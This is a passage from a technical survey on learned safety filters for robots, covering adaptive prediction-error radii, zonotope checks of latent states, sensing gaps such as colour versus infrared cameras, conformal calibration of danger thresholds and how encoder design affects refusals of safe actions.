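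At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the prediction error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new camera image. It uses past errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches for the lowest V within that radius instead of using V at the predicted point. The target miss rate is 20%, where a miss is an error larger than the radius. Each miss lowers a control parameter by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01, so the changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

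One study compared a new filter with three others in 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When conditions matched the training data, every filter rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed. When the model received camera images ten steps late, the new filter rescued about twice as many throws as the best of the other three. In a separate simulation with similar disturbances, the uncertainty-based filter had the fewest failures but often brought the arm to a standstill, because it treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe.

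Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. The limit can be loose. With the settings of the tomato test and a run of 100 steps, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 62% of steps, and it is guaranteed to hold only with a probability of at least 75%. The filter reacts only to errors that appear in z, so if a dangerous quantity never affects z, as with the unobservable coordinate described earlier, the measured error can stay at zero.

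### Checking a set of latent states

The state estimate that enters the encoder can be wrong too. For this reason, the quadrotor controller of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, checks every state that the measurement errors allow. It computes a latent set that is certain to contain the representations of all these states. The set is a zonotope: a centre c plus a sum of fixed vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Their barriers are linear, w · z + b, so the lowest value in the set is exactly

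w · c + b − Σ |w · gⱼ|

Suppose a barrier is 0.05 at the centre of a zonotope, and the zonotope's two vectors can lower it by 0.04 and 0.03. The lowest value in the zonotope is −0.02, which is unsafe, but a check of the centre alone passes. Wu and colleagues found 135 such blind spots in 3,324 checks. Some may be false alarms, because a zonotope can contain points that no allowed state produces. In one flight, the last blind spot occurred at 0.52 seconds, and the robot hit the gate at 1.32 seconds under the controller that checked only the centre.

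A simpler option is to subtract a fixed margin from the value at the centre. The quadrotor passed the gate safely in all five flights with the set check, but in only two of them with a fixed margin of 0.031. The set check lowered the vertical-clearance barrier by 0.070 on average and the load-swing barrier by 0.006, so the fixed margin was too small for vertical clearance and larger than needed for swing.

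### Quantities that the camera does not show

A set around the estimated state helps little if the sensors do not record the quantity that matters. Kim and colleagues distinguish two such problems. In an estimation gap, the observation does not show whether the robot is violating a safety constraint now. For example, a colour camera does not show the temperature of the overheating wax described earlier. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens but hard to foresee. An opaque bottle, for example, looks the same empty or full of rice until the rice comes out.

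When most examples are safe, high accuracy can hide how poorly safety can be estimated from the observations. A linear probe was 87% accurate at judging from colour images whether the wax was too hot, and 97% accurate from infrared images. But the colour images removed only an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while the infrared images removed an estimated 80%.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a vehicle on a hot plate. In the colour images, an overheated vehicle looked burnt only after it had left the plate. The filter trained on those images kept the vehicle on the plate, which avoided visible failures but let it overheat. When infrared images were added, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

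The additional sensor may be needed only in training. The researchers trained another world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan of wax off the hotplate in all 20 trials, whereas the filter trained only on colour images usually left it there. However, colour images do not reveal the temperature, so this filter intervened earlier and less consistently than one with an infrared camera.

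In the rice task, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the actions that caused a spill. A model that also received touch readings from the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues left the camera-only model's predictions unchanged and used conformal calibration to choose a lower predicted spill probability at which the robot stops pouring.

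### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the danger score at which a filter starts to refuse actions. In the earlier example, using the lowest score among 19 held-out unsafe actions as the threshold limited misses to 5%. With 99 such actions, the fifth-lowest score gives the same limit.

The filter lets a new unsafe action through only if its score is below the threshold, which places it among the five lowest of the 100 scores. If every place in the ranking is equally likely, the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, with n held-out cases and a level δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, a level of 1% requires at least 99 cases.

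The equal chances depend on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. It holds if the cases are independent draws from the same source and the engineers fix the scoring method before seeing them. Robot data can easily violate it. Successive moments of one run resemble each other, so Mootz and colleagues, in their study of conservatism, calibrate with only one unsafe action per recorded run. A filter also changes which states the robot visits, and Cao and Bansal warn that the calibration data may lack the recovery actions the filter triggers.

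The 5% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, about one calibration set in 20 gives a filter that misses more than 9% of unsafe actions. The 5% is also an average over situations, so it does not limit the miss rate for each kind of hazard. If 90% of hazards involve walls and 10% involve loose boxes, a filter that catches every wall hazard but misses half of the box hazards still has an overall miss rate of 5%.

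The guarantee also covers only the score that the engineers calibrated. Seo and colleagues set their uncertainty limit using recordings of familiar situations, so they can bound false alarms in those situations but not misses in unfamiliar ones. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify an outcome to avoid by showing the robot a picture of it. The method calibrates how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure, then applies that threshold to a learned safety value, whose errors the guarantee does not cover.

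### What a poor representation costs

The ranking argument makes no assumption about the encoder, so calibration gives every encoder the same bound on misses. Even random scores satisfy this bound. At a level of 5%, a filter with random scores accepts about 5% of unsafe actions, but it also accepts only about 5% of safe ones, so the robot can hardly do anything. With a better representation, the filter can refuse fewer safe actions at the same level.

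In the rice task, for example, Kim and colleagues calibrated both models with 50 spills at a level of 12%. After calibration, the camera-only filter stopped the robot at a predicted spill probability of 2%, and the filter with touch readings stopped it at 24%. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of 50 runs under either filter, close to the 12% level. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, it completed the motion in 60% of runs with touch readings and 18% without.

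Mootz and colleagues measure this cost from recorded transitions, each labelled as safe or as a hazard. They sort similar latent states and similar actions into groups, and call each combination of a state group and an action group a cell. A coarse filter makes one decision per cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. It is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a coarse filter must refuse if it is to accept no recorded hazard. The proof takes two lines:

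- Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including all the safe transitions in it, so it refuses at least the overlap.
- A filter that refuses exactly those cells accepts no hazard and refuses exactly the overlap, so this minimum is achievable.

Suppose one cell contains 40 safe transitions, another contains 50 safe ones and 1 hazard, and a third contains 10 safe ones and 20 hazards. The overlap is 60%, because 60 of the 100 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard, and 50 of those 60 are refused because of a single hazard.

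They compared three encoder designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. A block sits in a random place and appears only in the camera images. The researchers label an action as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either while the push lasts or while the ball brakes afterwards. The designs differ in where the safety labels enter:

- The planner encoder belongs to the world model and learns without safety labels.
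- The joint encoder also belongs to the world model, but its training includes the labels.
- The separate encoder learns from the labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged.

The researchers trained a classifier on each representation and calibrated it at a level of 2%:

| | Planner encoder | Joint encoder | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
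| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, but the one with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the others. The planner reached as many goals with this filter as with no filter. The share of runs that ended at a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended at the block fell from 11% to 1%.

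The planner encoder's filter met the 2% level overall but accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Its representation contains almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The planner encoder's filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The joint encoder's filter judged both scenes correctly in 10% of pairs, and the separate encoder's filter did so in 86%.

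The overlap does not predict how many safe actions a trained filter will refuse, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. The planner encoder's filter refused 30% of safe actions even though the overlap was 96%. The overlap also depends on the number of cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to between 84% and 86% for the planner encoder, and if every transition had its own cell, it would be zero for any encoder. It is therefore useful mainly for comparing encoders with the same number of cells.

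Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can learn from the representation, and on the chosen level. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and block refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one that used the separate encoder. At a level of 0.2%, the filters with the planner, joint and separate encoders refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions, respectively, while at 20% each refused about 4%.

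The calibration data came from random actions, but the planner chooses its actions to reach a goal. The 2% guarantee therefore does not cover the runs in which the researchers counted goals reached and collisions, and they leave extending the guarantee to them for future work.

Refusing an action prevents harm only if the backup action is safe. In the maze, the ball can brake to a halt. Mootz and colleagues prove that if the backup never turns a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one, the calibrated level also bounds the probability of leaving the recoverable states in one step. A robot holding a bag that has already begun to tip may have no such backup.
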